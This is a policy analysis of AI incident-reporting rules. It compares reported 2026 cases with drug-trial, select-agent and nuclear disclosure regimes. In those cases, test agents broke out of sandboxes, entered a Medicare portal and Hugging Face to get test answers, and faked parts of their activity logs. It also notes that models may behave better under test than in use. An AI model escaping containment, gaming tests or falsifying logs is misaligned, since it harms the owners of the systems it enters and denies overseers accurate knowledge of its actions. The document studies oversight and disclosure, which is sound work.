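| AI Incident Reporting Act | Discovery of a dangerous capability, breach or incident | Only if testing revealed a danger first | Introduced, June 2026 |
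| Senate draft | Planned release of an advanced model | No, unless safety tests had to come first | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Use of AI to build new models | Only if disclosure had to come first | Proposal, October 2026 |

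## When governments learned that AI agents had entered outside systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that its AI models had entered real computer systems without permission. In the four cases below, the agents were taking part in the developers' own tests, so a law that applies only once a model is released would not have covered those tests.

### The four cases

In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got past the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read non-public files. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

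In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) described the incident in a public statement on 21 July.

Anthropic's Claude models also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*.

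| Case | Event | Developer knew | An authority heard | The public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August (55 days) | 10 September (84 days) | 23 September (97 days) |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 18 to 20 July (7 to 9 days) | By 16 July, from Hugging Face (5 days at most) | 16 July for the break-in (5 days), 21 July for OpenAI's part in it (10 days) |
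| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | No public date | No public date | 30 July (91 to 120 days) |
| Google, three companies | May | No public date | No public date | September (93 to 152 days) |

Each lag is counted from the first day of the event. Press reports give only the month in which the Anthropic and Google cases began, so those lags are ranges.

### Medicare

This is the best documented of the four cases because an Australian minister tabled emails and text messages about it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the dates. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). The Hugging Face case prompted OpenAI's security team to review billions of past test and training runs, and the team had recorded the breach by 12 August.

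At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read it until a routine check almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a flaw. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September.

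Of the 84 days, 55 passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. (The total is 83 if both dates are counted in Australian time.) During those 29 days, anyone else who found the portal's flaw could presumably still have exploited it, and only OpenAI was in a position to warn the agency. On 26 August, in the middle of this period, OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face case.

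Part of the delay came from the government, because the portal's operators had not noticed the intrusion in June. Albanese said an investigation would examine why they missed it.

### Hugging Face

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to the police and other law enforcement agencies, and published an account on 16 July. The company did not yet know whose agent was responsible.

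The FBI knew of the activity before OpenAI did, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Paganini (2026), relaying the same investigation, reports that OpenAI staff found the evidence in their own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had published its account, and that the two companies first discussed it on or around 20 July. OpenAI said that its security team discovered the activity internally and that the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies", which it did not list. Both accounts of the discovery could be true if the team searched its logs because of Hugging Face's post.

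The White House learned of the incident soon after OpenAI disclosed it. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

OpenAI may have had an earlier warning. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company detected irregular activity by its agents in May. OpenAI later let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the case, but they looked only at 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Their report therefore can't show when OpenAI should have known.

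### Anthropic and Google

Much less is public about these two cases. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches Anthropic disclosed on 30 July began in April, at least three months earlier. Press accounts have not given the date when Anthropic discovered the breaches or any date when it told an authority. The same is true of Google.

It is therefore impossible to tell whether the two companies took months to notice what their models had done or noticed early and took months to report it. A regulator would treat these cases differently, because better monitoring would shorten a delay in noticing, while a legal deadline would shorten a delay in reporting.

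### Whether any law required a report

No public record shows that a developer reported any of the four cases under California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so a developer could have filed one without the public knowing. But on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face case "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases, or an incident in May in which OpenAI agents took over a German website.

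Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, therefore concentrated on the remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls. They thought the Hugging Face case might meet parts of this test but probably not all of it:

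- Whether the agents deceived OpenAI was unclear in July, because nobody outside the company knew if they had tried to hide what they did.
- The exception for tests arguably did not apply. It covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability.
- The hardest part was showing that the case demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, given that nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

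On the second point, the public broadcaster KQED reports instead that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording of the act, which excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

The first point became easier to argue in late August, when METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That was too late to affect the fifteen-day deadline, which fell on 4 August if OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July. OpenAI could have examined the logs sooner than METR did, but the law let it make the first judgement about what they meant. Arnold and Llerena object to this design in general, because a developer currently needs the information that a report is supposed to produce before it knows whether to report.

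A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the act was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the case. California's Attorney General has opened an investigation into the hack.

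In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach would probably fit this definition because the agent read non-public files, but the Hugging Face case prompted the request.

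SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk would not have helped in the Medicare case either. A summary sent at the end of June could not have mentioned the breach, because OpenAI had not yet found it. A later summary would have had to mention it only if the company treated the breach as part of a catastrophic risk.

### What officials said about the delay

Albanese said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken until September to notify his government, and that Australia had conveyed its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His government set up a taskforce on the breach.

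On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on AI and apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the inquiry's chair used the words "utterly unacceptable". Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's belated email.

Members asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon answered that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. He also said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for what he called its voluntary actions, so the company evidently did not think the law required it to write. He concluded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according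 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering.

In the United States, members of Congress complained more about detection than about notification. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Altman to ask for a briefing. In the letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the Hugging Face attack as it happened.

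Arnold and Llerena see a case for slower deadlines in many incidents, including ones like Hugging Face's, so that a company can focus on repairs first. Where early reporting would get in the way, they suggest a bare notice followed by a full report. That seems right for the regulator, which can wait for the details. The owner of the affected system needs to know sooner, because it can't fix a flaw it hasn't heard about.

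### The Medicare case on the older clocks

None of the older regimes covers AI agents, but applying their deadlines to the Medicare dates shows how much earlier the Australian government might have heard about the breach. The table applies each rule as if it covered the breach, and assumes that OpenAI first learned of it on 12 August, the latest date that fits the documents.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Notice due | Days from the breach |
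|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent registration | Wanting to hold a listed germ | Before OpenAI had the model | Before it |
| IND, first filing | Planning the first use | 19 May at the latest | 30 days before |
| Select agent release report | Discovering the release | 12 August | 55 |
| IND, death or life-threatening reaction | First receiving the information | 19 August | 62 |
| IND, other serious reaction | Deciding that it qualifies | 27 August or later | 70 or more |
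| Atomic Energy Act invention report | Recognising what the invention is useful for | 8 February 2027 | 235 |
| What OpenAI did | Its own choice | 10 September | 84 |

Every deadline that follows an event starts only when the developer learns of the event. The strictest rule, which requires an immediate report of an escaped germ, would have brought the notice forward by 29 days, but the other 55 days of delay would have remained. The invention report would have come five months after OpenAI's email. The table omits the secrecy rule for Restricted Data because that rule has no deadline.

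The AI laws have the same limit. If the breach had counted as an incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, and the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois will apply from January 2027 would have fallen on 15 August. Because these deadlines run from discovery, a developer that checks its logs once a year could meet either one and still report a breach about a year after it happened.

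A legislature could set an earlier deadline by counting from the moment the developer had the evidence. OpenAI's records evidently contained enough for its reviewers to reconstruct the breach in August, just as the patients' files in the Gelsinger gene therapy trial contained the earlier liver reactions. If the FDA's seven-day deadline ran from the day the records existed, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 25 June. This rule would push companies to check their logs quickly. But it might be unfair to hold a company responsible for knowing everything in its records of billions of runs, and a company that feared the deadline might keep fewer logs.

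### What a filing before the test could have contained

Suppose American law had required an IND-style filing before OpenAI first ran this agent in a test with access to the internet. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, so the filing would have been due by 19 May. Following the FDA's list, it could have told officials:

- that the agent lacked the safeguards OpenAI builds into its public models;
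- what kinds of task it would get, how many runs OpenAI planned and which parts of the internet it could reach;
- what it was supposed to do when a website refused access;
- who would watch the runs, and how soon they would notice if an agent went where it should not;
- any earlier trouble, including the irregular activity that OpenAI is reported to have detected in May, if it came before the filing.

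The last item would have depended on timing. But under a duty like the FDA's fifteen-day rule for later findings, officials could have learned of the May activity before the Medicare breach, if OpenAI had recognised the activity's importance.

The filing would not have covered the breach itself. The agent had the routine job of researching medical spending, and a reviewer reading the plan would probably have found nothing alarming in it. The agent turned to the Medicare portal only after failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI could not have named Services Australia in May as an organisation at risk, and nobody is known to have reported the portal's flaw before then.

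A duty to notify government of tests of dangerous abilities would have covered the Hugging Face test but not the Medicare test. In the Hugging Face test, OpenAI was deliberately measuring hacking ability and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. A trigger that covered both tests would have to be broader, such as running an unreleased agent with fewer safeguards than the public version, and would produce many more filings.

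Monitoring would have been the most useful item in the filing. An official with the FDA's power to hold a trial for lack of information could have refused to let the test start until OpenAI explained how it would detect an agent that ignored a website's restrictions. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training models in real time during tests, and that this let it warn the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This is only one case, reported by the company itself, but the Medicare warning took 84 days.

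Even a perfect filing would have gone to an agency in Washington. Australia would have heard only if that agency had passed it on, or if OpenAI had also been required to notify the owner of any system its agents entered.

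## Speed and enforcement compared across the cases

The table compares the three older regimes with two rules written for AI: the Commerce Department's reporting rule, which followed President Biden's 2023 order, and California's SB 53.

| | Drug trials (IND) | Select agents | Restricted Data | 2023 training-run rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Plan to give a new drug to people | Wish to hold a listed germ or toxin | Creating the information; for the invention report, recognising its use | Training run above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Risk assessment of internal use, or discovery of a critical safety incident |
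| When the government hears | 30 days before the first dose | Before the first sample arrives | No filing under the secrecy rule; up to 180 days after an invention | From six months before a run to about three months after it starts | Every three months for summaries; within 15 days of discovery for incidents |
| Power to stop the work | FDA can order a clinical hold | CDC or APHIS can refuse, suspend or revoke registration | A judge can forbid disclosure | None | None |
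| Inspection | Trial records, at reasonable times | Registered sites, without warning | Licence holders and contractors only | Legally possible, no known use | None |
| Heaviest penalty | 3 years in prison | 10 years in prison | Life in prison | 1 year in prison and a $10,000 fine | $1 million fine per violation |
| How undeclared work came to light | A death, journalists | Holders' own reports, chance finds | The researchers, or people they told | No known case | No known case |

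### How soon governments heard

The FDA sometimes knows of a drug trial well before the thirty days begin. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a company with a drug for a life-threatening illness can ask to meet reviewers before it files, to agree on the animal studies it will need.

Laboratories notify the select agent program before they receive their first sample, unless they already hold a germ when officials list it. In October 2012 the CDC listed the SARS virus and two viruses that cause haemorrhagic fever. According to eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), existing holders had sixty days, until 4 December, to notify the agency. Those without a registration had until April 2013 to comply in full.

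Officials learned much more slowly of work and accidents that nobody had declared.

| What officials did not know about | What revealed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hexamethonium study at Johns Hopkins, 2001 | A volunteer's death | About a month from her dose |
| Article on the hydrogen bomb, 1978 to 1979 | An academic who had received a draft, then the editors | About six months |
| Infection at Texas A&M, 2006 | A campaign group's request for records | About a year from the diagnosis |
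| Herpes vaccine trial on St Kitts, 2016 | Journalists | More than a year |
| Herpes vaccine injections in Illinois, 2013 | Journalists | About four years |
| Smallpox vials in an FDA laboratory | Staff clearing a cold-storage room | 11 years from the start of compulsory registration |
| Reedley warehouse | A city code officer | Start unknown; CDC staff visited five months after she found it |

The delay was shortest at Johns Hopkins because Ellen Roche died. If she had recovered, the FDA might never have heard of the study. Typical delays are probably longer than these, since the cases include only work that was eventually discovered. The FDA may have heard about the St Kitts trial somewhat earlier, from participants, but routine federal inspections uncovered none of the seven cases.

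Holders do sometimes come forward. Laboratories have reported forgotten select agents, but many of them had found a departed colleague's samples and had little to hide. William Halford had a much stronger reason to conceal his work, because he gave the herpes injections himself.

A shorter deadline would have changed little in most of these cases. New York's deadline for incident reports is only twelve days shorter than California's. As the Medicare case showed, a deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten the delay before discovery. Better detection could reveal undeclared work a year or more sooner.

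### Why people file

The drug rules rely most on the sponsor's wish to sell the drug. They also give sponsors a reason to police the doctors who run their trials. Under the eCFR rules, an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules can lose the right to run any study that supports an application to the FDA, including studies of medical devices and tobacco products. The FDA then re-examines applications that used the investigator's data, and it can withdraw a drug's approval if the remaining evidence is too weak. A sponsor that finds an investigator breaking the rules must either bring the investigator into compliance or stop sending them the drug, end their part in the trial and notify the FDA.

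Individual researchers with nothing to sell also file INDs, which the hope of approval can't explain. They often need a company's experimental drug, and a company that ships one without an exemption commits a crime. Control of supply therefore gives the FDA leverage over researchers who want nothing else from it. The FDA had no such leverage over Halford, who made his own vaccine.

The select agent program relies even more on controlling supply. OpenJurist's *18 USC 175b* gives a maximum of five years in prison for transferring a listed agent to someone the supplier has reasonable cause to believe is unregistered, so suppliers have a reason to check customers. Small amounts of toxin are exempt, up to a milligram of botulinum toxin or a gram of ricin for each lead scientist, but under the eCFR rules the seller must still record who the buyer is and why they need the toxin, and must report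 suspicious activity to the CDC. These controls can't stop someone who already has the germ, as the smallpox vials showed, or who can build it from ordered DNA.

Personal vetting adds another incentive, because a scientist can lose her own access and her employer can lose its certificate. An employer must tell the program immediately when it ends anyone's access, and explain why. The program may deny access to anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of knowing involvement with a terrorist organisation, even without a conviction.

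Vetting and registration are expensive. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 Act, and estimated that each published paper cost two to five times as much public money afterwards. Some of the increase may reflect a surge in biodefence funding rather than the rules. But high costs give a laboratory a reason to give up an agent, which is legal, and also a reason not to declare one.

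Professional gatekeepers can enforce a filing requirement without any legal power. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its researchers had entered it in a public register. The policy took effect in July 2005. Deborah Zarin and two colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the main American register, found that the number of registered trials rose 73 percent between May and October of that year, from 13,153 to 22,714. A 1997 law had already required researchers to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, but the journals' threat evidently led many more to register. Registering a trial is separate from filing an IND with the FDA, so the study shows how researchers respond to journals but doesn't measure how many trials lacked an IND.

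Ethics boards are a less reliable check on missing INDs. The board at Johns Hopkins approved the hexamethonium study although nobody had filed an IND, and Halford did his work without board review. Insurers could refuse to cover a study that lacked the required filing, but no insurer is known to have stopped or exposed any of the work described here.

Companies reported nuclear research because they wanted patents, permission or the government's data. The Atomic Energy Act offers no comparable incentive to a journalist who wants to publish, so officials have to threaten prosecution or go to court to stop publication.

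The Commerce Department's 2024 survey depended on a few prominent companies that had reason to stay on good terms with the federal government, while SB 53 depends mostly on fines and on employees noticing that something has gone wrong and speaking up. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must give staff who manage critical safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly.

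### Penalties and dependence on the regulator

The cases suggest that needing something from the regulator encourages compliance more than a heavy penalty does. Restricted Data violations carry the longest prison sentence in the table. Yet in 1979 Charles Hansen, who wanted nothing the Energy Department could withhold, sent his letter about the hydrogen bomb to several newspapers while a court was blocking a similar article.

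The Act's duty to report inventions has produced little litigation either. OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2181* lists only six court decisions that applied the 1946 section containing this duty. The leading one, *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), was about a patent on a bacterium. The website includes few recent cases, but the count suggests that officials have seldom gone to court over a missing report.

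Fines for breaking the select agent rules also look too small to explain why most laboratories comply. CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* gives a maximum of $500,000 per violation for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation, but HHS-OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive* lists a Missouri corporation that paid $25,000 in April 2007. The fines averaged roughly $30,000 across all the laboratories that the CDC had referred by 2015, including those that paid nothing. Losing a certificate would be a far heavier penalty. Under the eCFR rules, a laboratory must immediately stop using every agent that a revocation covers, even if it appeals.

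Research on a different drug-trial duty gives the claim some support. American law requires sponsors of many trials to post their results publicly within a year of finishing. A 2020 study in *The Lancet* by Nicholas DeVito and two colleagues at Oxford University examined 4,209 trials and found that only 41 percent had met the deadline. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone at the time of the study. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside the government. Companies need the FDA's approval for their products, so one would expect this pattern if dependence on the regulator mattered.

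In the same study, the odds of reporting on time were almost twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for sponsors with few, a much larger gap than the one between companies and other sponsors. Large sponsors can afford staff who work only on meeting deadlines, so some of the apparent effect of dependence on the regulator may be due to administrative capacity.

The best evidence that fines work comes from pollution control. In 2005 Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward published a study of American pulp and paper mills, which hold permits and regularly report what they discharge into rivers. One additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from mills that had not been fined but had seen that the regulator was willing to act. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. A regulator that relies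 on goodwill alone may therefore get much less compliance than one that also issues fines.

These mills were already known to the regulator, however, and their own reports made violations easy to find. This fits a 2013 review of research on crime by Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon, which concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The select agent program made almost as many inspections in 2024 as it had registered organisations, so a registered laboratory has good reason to expect a visit. An unregistered laboratory can expect no inspection, and a higher maximum fine would not make one more likely.

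Needing a regulator's permission encourages researchers to file at the start, but it discourages them from reporting trouble later, when a report could lead the regulator to withdraw that permission. The doctors in Jesse Gelsinger's gene therapy trial needed the FDA's consent to continue, Texas A&M needed its certificate, and both kept quiet about bad news that might have stopped their work. The threat of a fine for concealing an accident can offset the fear of losing permission.

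A severe response to a report can discourage others from reporting. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that thirty vials of the bacterium were missing, and many FBI agents came to the campus. He told them that he had destroyed the vials by accident, then withdrew the statement. A jury acquitted him of most of the charges about the missing vials but convicted him on 47 other counts, mainly over his research finances but also over plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the required permit. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

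The Federal Select Agent Program still notifies the FBI of possible crimes, including unauthorised possession and reported thefts, according to its *Compliance Infographics*. A scientist who finds a gap in her inventory might conclude from Butler's case that it is safer to correct the list quietly. But registered laboratories reported dozens of releases in 2024, which shows that many expect the program to be lenient when they honestly report an accident. Legislators who want early reports could reinforce that expectation by setting a much heavier penalty for hiding an accident than for having one.

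## Where AI research does not fit the older models

The older regimes depend on features of drugs, pathogens and fissile material that AI models lack. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what conditions an industry must meet for FDA-style approval to work. In *Catching bugs*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) look for lessons in the select agent program, drawing partly on interviews with three former CDC officials. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) ask which limits on AI research and model release American courts would accept, and use the Atomic Energy Act as their precedent for secrecy.

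These papers deal mainly with approval, licensing and secrecy. A notice rule demands less of officials because they need only enough information to ask good questions, not a standard for approving or rejecting a model. Several of the difficulties below are therefore serious for approval but milder for notice.

### Nobody knows what a model can do until it exists

A company planning a drug trial can name the compound, and a laboratory that wants plague bacteria can name the germ. An AI developer can also name the model it plans to train, but officials learn little from the name because the developer can find out what the model can do only by training and testing it.

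Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Such a system needs a clear unit to regulate. For the FDA, that unit is the molecule, even more than the company that makes it. A molecule stays the same from the first animal test to the last patient, so the agency can pool results from thousands of people. A developer can change an AI model at any point, such as by training it further on a narrower set of examples or connecting it to software that lets it act on its own, and either step can change how dangerous it is. Officials would have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, and whether they can learn anything about one model from an accident with another.

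The FDA also benefits from long experience. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and reviewers know which signs to look for and how to estimate the odds from a trial. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet put probabilities on the harms of advanced AI, and they expect some harms that nobody has imagined. They compare red-team tests with the stress tests that financial regulators use to check whether an institution would survive a hypothetical crisis. The stress tests that regulators ran before the crash of 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also learn in training to behave better in tests than in use.

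Biologists met a similar problem with the select agent list. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council considered whether officials could replace the fixed list with predictions from a germ's genetic sequence. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, the committee concluded that it would be decades, and perhaps more than a century, before anyone could predict features such as virulence with the certainty that regulation requires. Part of the danger also depends on factors outside the sequence, such as whether doctors have a treatment.

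Anderson-Samways and Acharya see the same obstacle in AI, where abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. They conclude that governments may need to invest in better prediction and pause development until it improves. The committee itself suggested a milder step, keeping a database of sequences that could contribute to a threat and marking them with a "yellow flag". Anderson-Samways and Acharya propose an AI version, in which evaluators would identify features shared by models that turned out to have dangerous abilities, such as unusual size or unfamiliar training data, and watch for them in new models.

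The drug rules offer a good answer to this objection. A sponsor files an IND because it plans to give a compound to a person before anyone knows what will happen, not because it knows the compound is dangerous. The compute thresholds in the AI laws work the same way. On this view, ignorance about a new model is a reason to require a filing.

The comparison with drug trials is only partly convincing, because an FDA reviewer can read animal studies before a trial begins. Before a training run, an AI developer has only the results of its earlier or smaller models, which are a poor guide to the new model if new abilities appear suddenly. Officials would therefore learn little about the danger from a single filing before training, and would need another after the first tests.

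Canada's pathogen rules suggest how the two could fit together. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, a Canadian laboratory needs a licence for most work with human pathogens, whether or not they are on the country's list of especially sensitive agents. Listed agents account for only 0.2 percent of the regulated work. To get a licence, a research laboratory must explain how it will manage the risks of its work, including the risk of engineering a more dangerous pathogen. If an activity could make a pathogen more virulent or easier to spread, staff must report it to the licence holder and the laboratory's safety officer. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call the system relatively good but found little direct evidence of how well it performs.

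For AI, the equivalent would be a standing registration of the company and a duty to report surprising test results. New York and Illinois will require a basic form of registration from January 2027, and Representative Moran's incident reporting bill includes a duty to report such results.

### AI has no first dose

A drug trial begins when the first volunteer takes the drug, but an AI model comes into use gradually. Researchers test unfinished versions during training, and the model later gets tools and longer tasks.

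Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a requirement could apply to a large training run, to certain changes made to a model after its main training, or to the operation of a data centre where developers train and store regulated models. They want it to apply before release because a model is a risk as soon as it exists. Few people would bother to steal a drug that failed in trials, but a thief could use an unreleased model.

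The 2026 incidents suggest that developers could also notify government before they first give an unreleased model access to systems outside the company, and before they first use a model to build the next one.

| When the developer would file | What would start the duty | What the developer could describe | Medicare test | Hugging Face test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Planned computing above a threshold | Size, purpose, security and results from earlier models | Covers the model, not the test | Covers the models, not the test |
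| Before internal use with outside access | First connection to systems the developer does not own | Test results, safeguards, permitted tasks and monitoring | Covered | Covered only if the rule includes tests that the developer believes it has sealed off |
| Before use in building the next model | Permission to change training code or launch training runs | The tasks, and how staff check the work | Not covered | Not covered |

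Requiring notice **before a large training run** is the earliest of the three options and the easiest to define, and it would produce few filings. The developer also knows least at this point. Mark and Scher see a legal advantage in acting early. The Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away something to which a person is entitled, and courts are unlikely to find that a developer is entitled to a model that does not yet exist. Refusing permission before training would therefore be easier to defend than withdrawing it afterwards. But the developer may already have spent heavily on design, so Mark and Scher advise legislators to state exactly when the right to continue begins.

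Requiring notice before internal use with outside access comes closest to requiring it before the first dose in a drug trial, because that is when the model can first affect strangers. If a rule requiring thirty days' notice at this point had applied to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the company had given the model outside access on its first day of internal use, officials would have heard by 25 January 2026, more than ten weeks before the public announcement.

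The Hugging Face case shows how easily the wording could fail. OpenAI had meant to keep those agents in a closed environment, so it could have said in good faith that they had no outside access. The rule would have to cover tests of hacking ability even when the developer expects its barriers to hold.

AI developers also could not file for every run, since OpenAI's review of its past test and training runs covered billions of them. Under the FDA's rules, a sponsor waits thirty days once and can then add studies to the same IND. An AI developer could likewise file once for each model, describe the kinds of task the model will attempt, and send an amendment to add a new kind.

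Developers could be required to notify government before they use a model to help build the next one. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed disclosure of this use in October 2026. The start of this use is hard to define, because a model that suggests one line of code is helping to build its successor in a trivial sense. A clearer trigger would be the developer's decision to let a model change training code or launch a training run without a person approving each step, which the company's access controls would normally record. But a developer could avoid the trigger by having a person approve steps without really reading them.

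The select agent program is a precedent for skipping the question of first use. It requires a certificate before a laboratory has the germ, so nobody has to determine when an experiment began. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think this timing is right for germs because handling them is itself dangerous, and they argue that rules on the riskiest AI models should also begin at the research stage.

Two figures suggest that the program works. The first is that it suspended or revoked ten registrations from 2003 to 2016. Comparing that total with the roughly 300 organisations registered in 2016 makes enforcement look more frequent than it was, because ten in fourteen years is less than one a year. The second figure is stronger. Between January 2014 and December 2021, laboratories asked the program about 113 experiments that might have needed special approval. Twenty of them did, and officials refused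 eight because the work could have made a human disease harder to control. In those eight cases, asking first probably prevented a risky experiment. But officials could do this because the rules already described the dangerous experiments, and no comparable description exists for AI training.

### Weights copy easily, but large data centres are few

An inspector can count vials of anthrax or weigh plutonium, but an inventory would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy the computer file and leave the original in place. Supply controls do not help either. A supplier must refuse plague bacteria to an unregistered customer, but a developer can copy its own model without a supplier.

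Mark and Scher see this as the weak point of the nuclear comparison. The basic physics of the bomb was public before the war, but building one still required materials that ordinary people could not get. The barriers to AI development are much lower, and Mark and Scher expect them to fall further as chips and methods improve. Secrets are also harder to keep than they were in 1946. In early 2023, classified American documents about the war in Ukraine spread through chat rooms on Discord, an online messaging service, before the FBI arrested a suspect, Jack Teixeira. Someone who obtained secret AI research this way could start using it on a personal computer.

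Training the largest models still takes an enormous amount of equipment. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a company renting out computing power could notice a very large training run even if the developer told nobody. Spending on chips and electricity also leaves traces. If only a handful of companies can afford such runs, regulators have a manageable number to watch.

Undeclared AI training could be easier to find than undeclared biology, because a training run above the legal thresholds needs thousands of specialised chips and a large power supply. The Reedley laboratory, by contrast, fitted inside a warehouse and was discovered because of a garden hose. Officials could ask chip makers, electricity companies and cloud providers what they had sold, and compare the answers with developers' filings. Mark and Scher think the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department used for its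 2024 survey, might let the government require computing providers to report large training runs, although they doubt that it could support limits on releasing models.

Monitoring large data centres is a good way to look for undeclared training of the biggest models, but it works less well for internal use. Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it, and a data centre running a secret model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Some developers own their data centres, so no outside provider would see the work. Monitoring would also miss capable models trained with less computing, such as DeepSeek's V3. It is poorly suited to detecting most of what went wrong in 2026, when the agents were already running.

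Training may also move abroad. Carpenter and Ezell expect countries with lighter rules to attract laboratories and data centres, and they consider common international rules more important for AI than for drugs because the harm could spread further. But they note that European drug regulators, once more lenient than the FDA, later moved towards the American standard rather than weakening it.

Germs are harder to contain than the comparison with model weights suggests. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a single cell, and the scientists who rebuilt horsepox ordered its DNA by mail. The select agent program deals with this by controlling people and places as well as vials, with background checks, locked rooms and records of who enters. A government could apply most of these measures to the few companies that hold the weights of the most capable AI models. It could also require them to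 report a suspected theft even if no one has been harmed yet, which California's law does not do.

### A developer that sells nothing needs no approval

Drug companies behave well towards the FDA partly because they depend on its future decisions. Patents expire, so the newest drugs earn the most, and even a rich company needs the agency's approval for its next drug. Carpenter and Ezell add that the FDA's power to refuse approval strengthens all its other rules. It can dictate how companies run their trials because it will later judge the results, and companies test more than they otherwise would because they expect a strict review.

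Drug companies notify the government mainly because they need its approval to sell their products. A developer that uses an AI model only inside the company needs no such approval, and it can recover the model's cost by using it to write code or speed up research. Even a company that plans to sell its model needs no federal approval in the United States, since the executive order of June 2026 rules out compulsory preclearance. A notice rule for AI would therefore lack this incentive.

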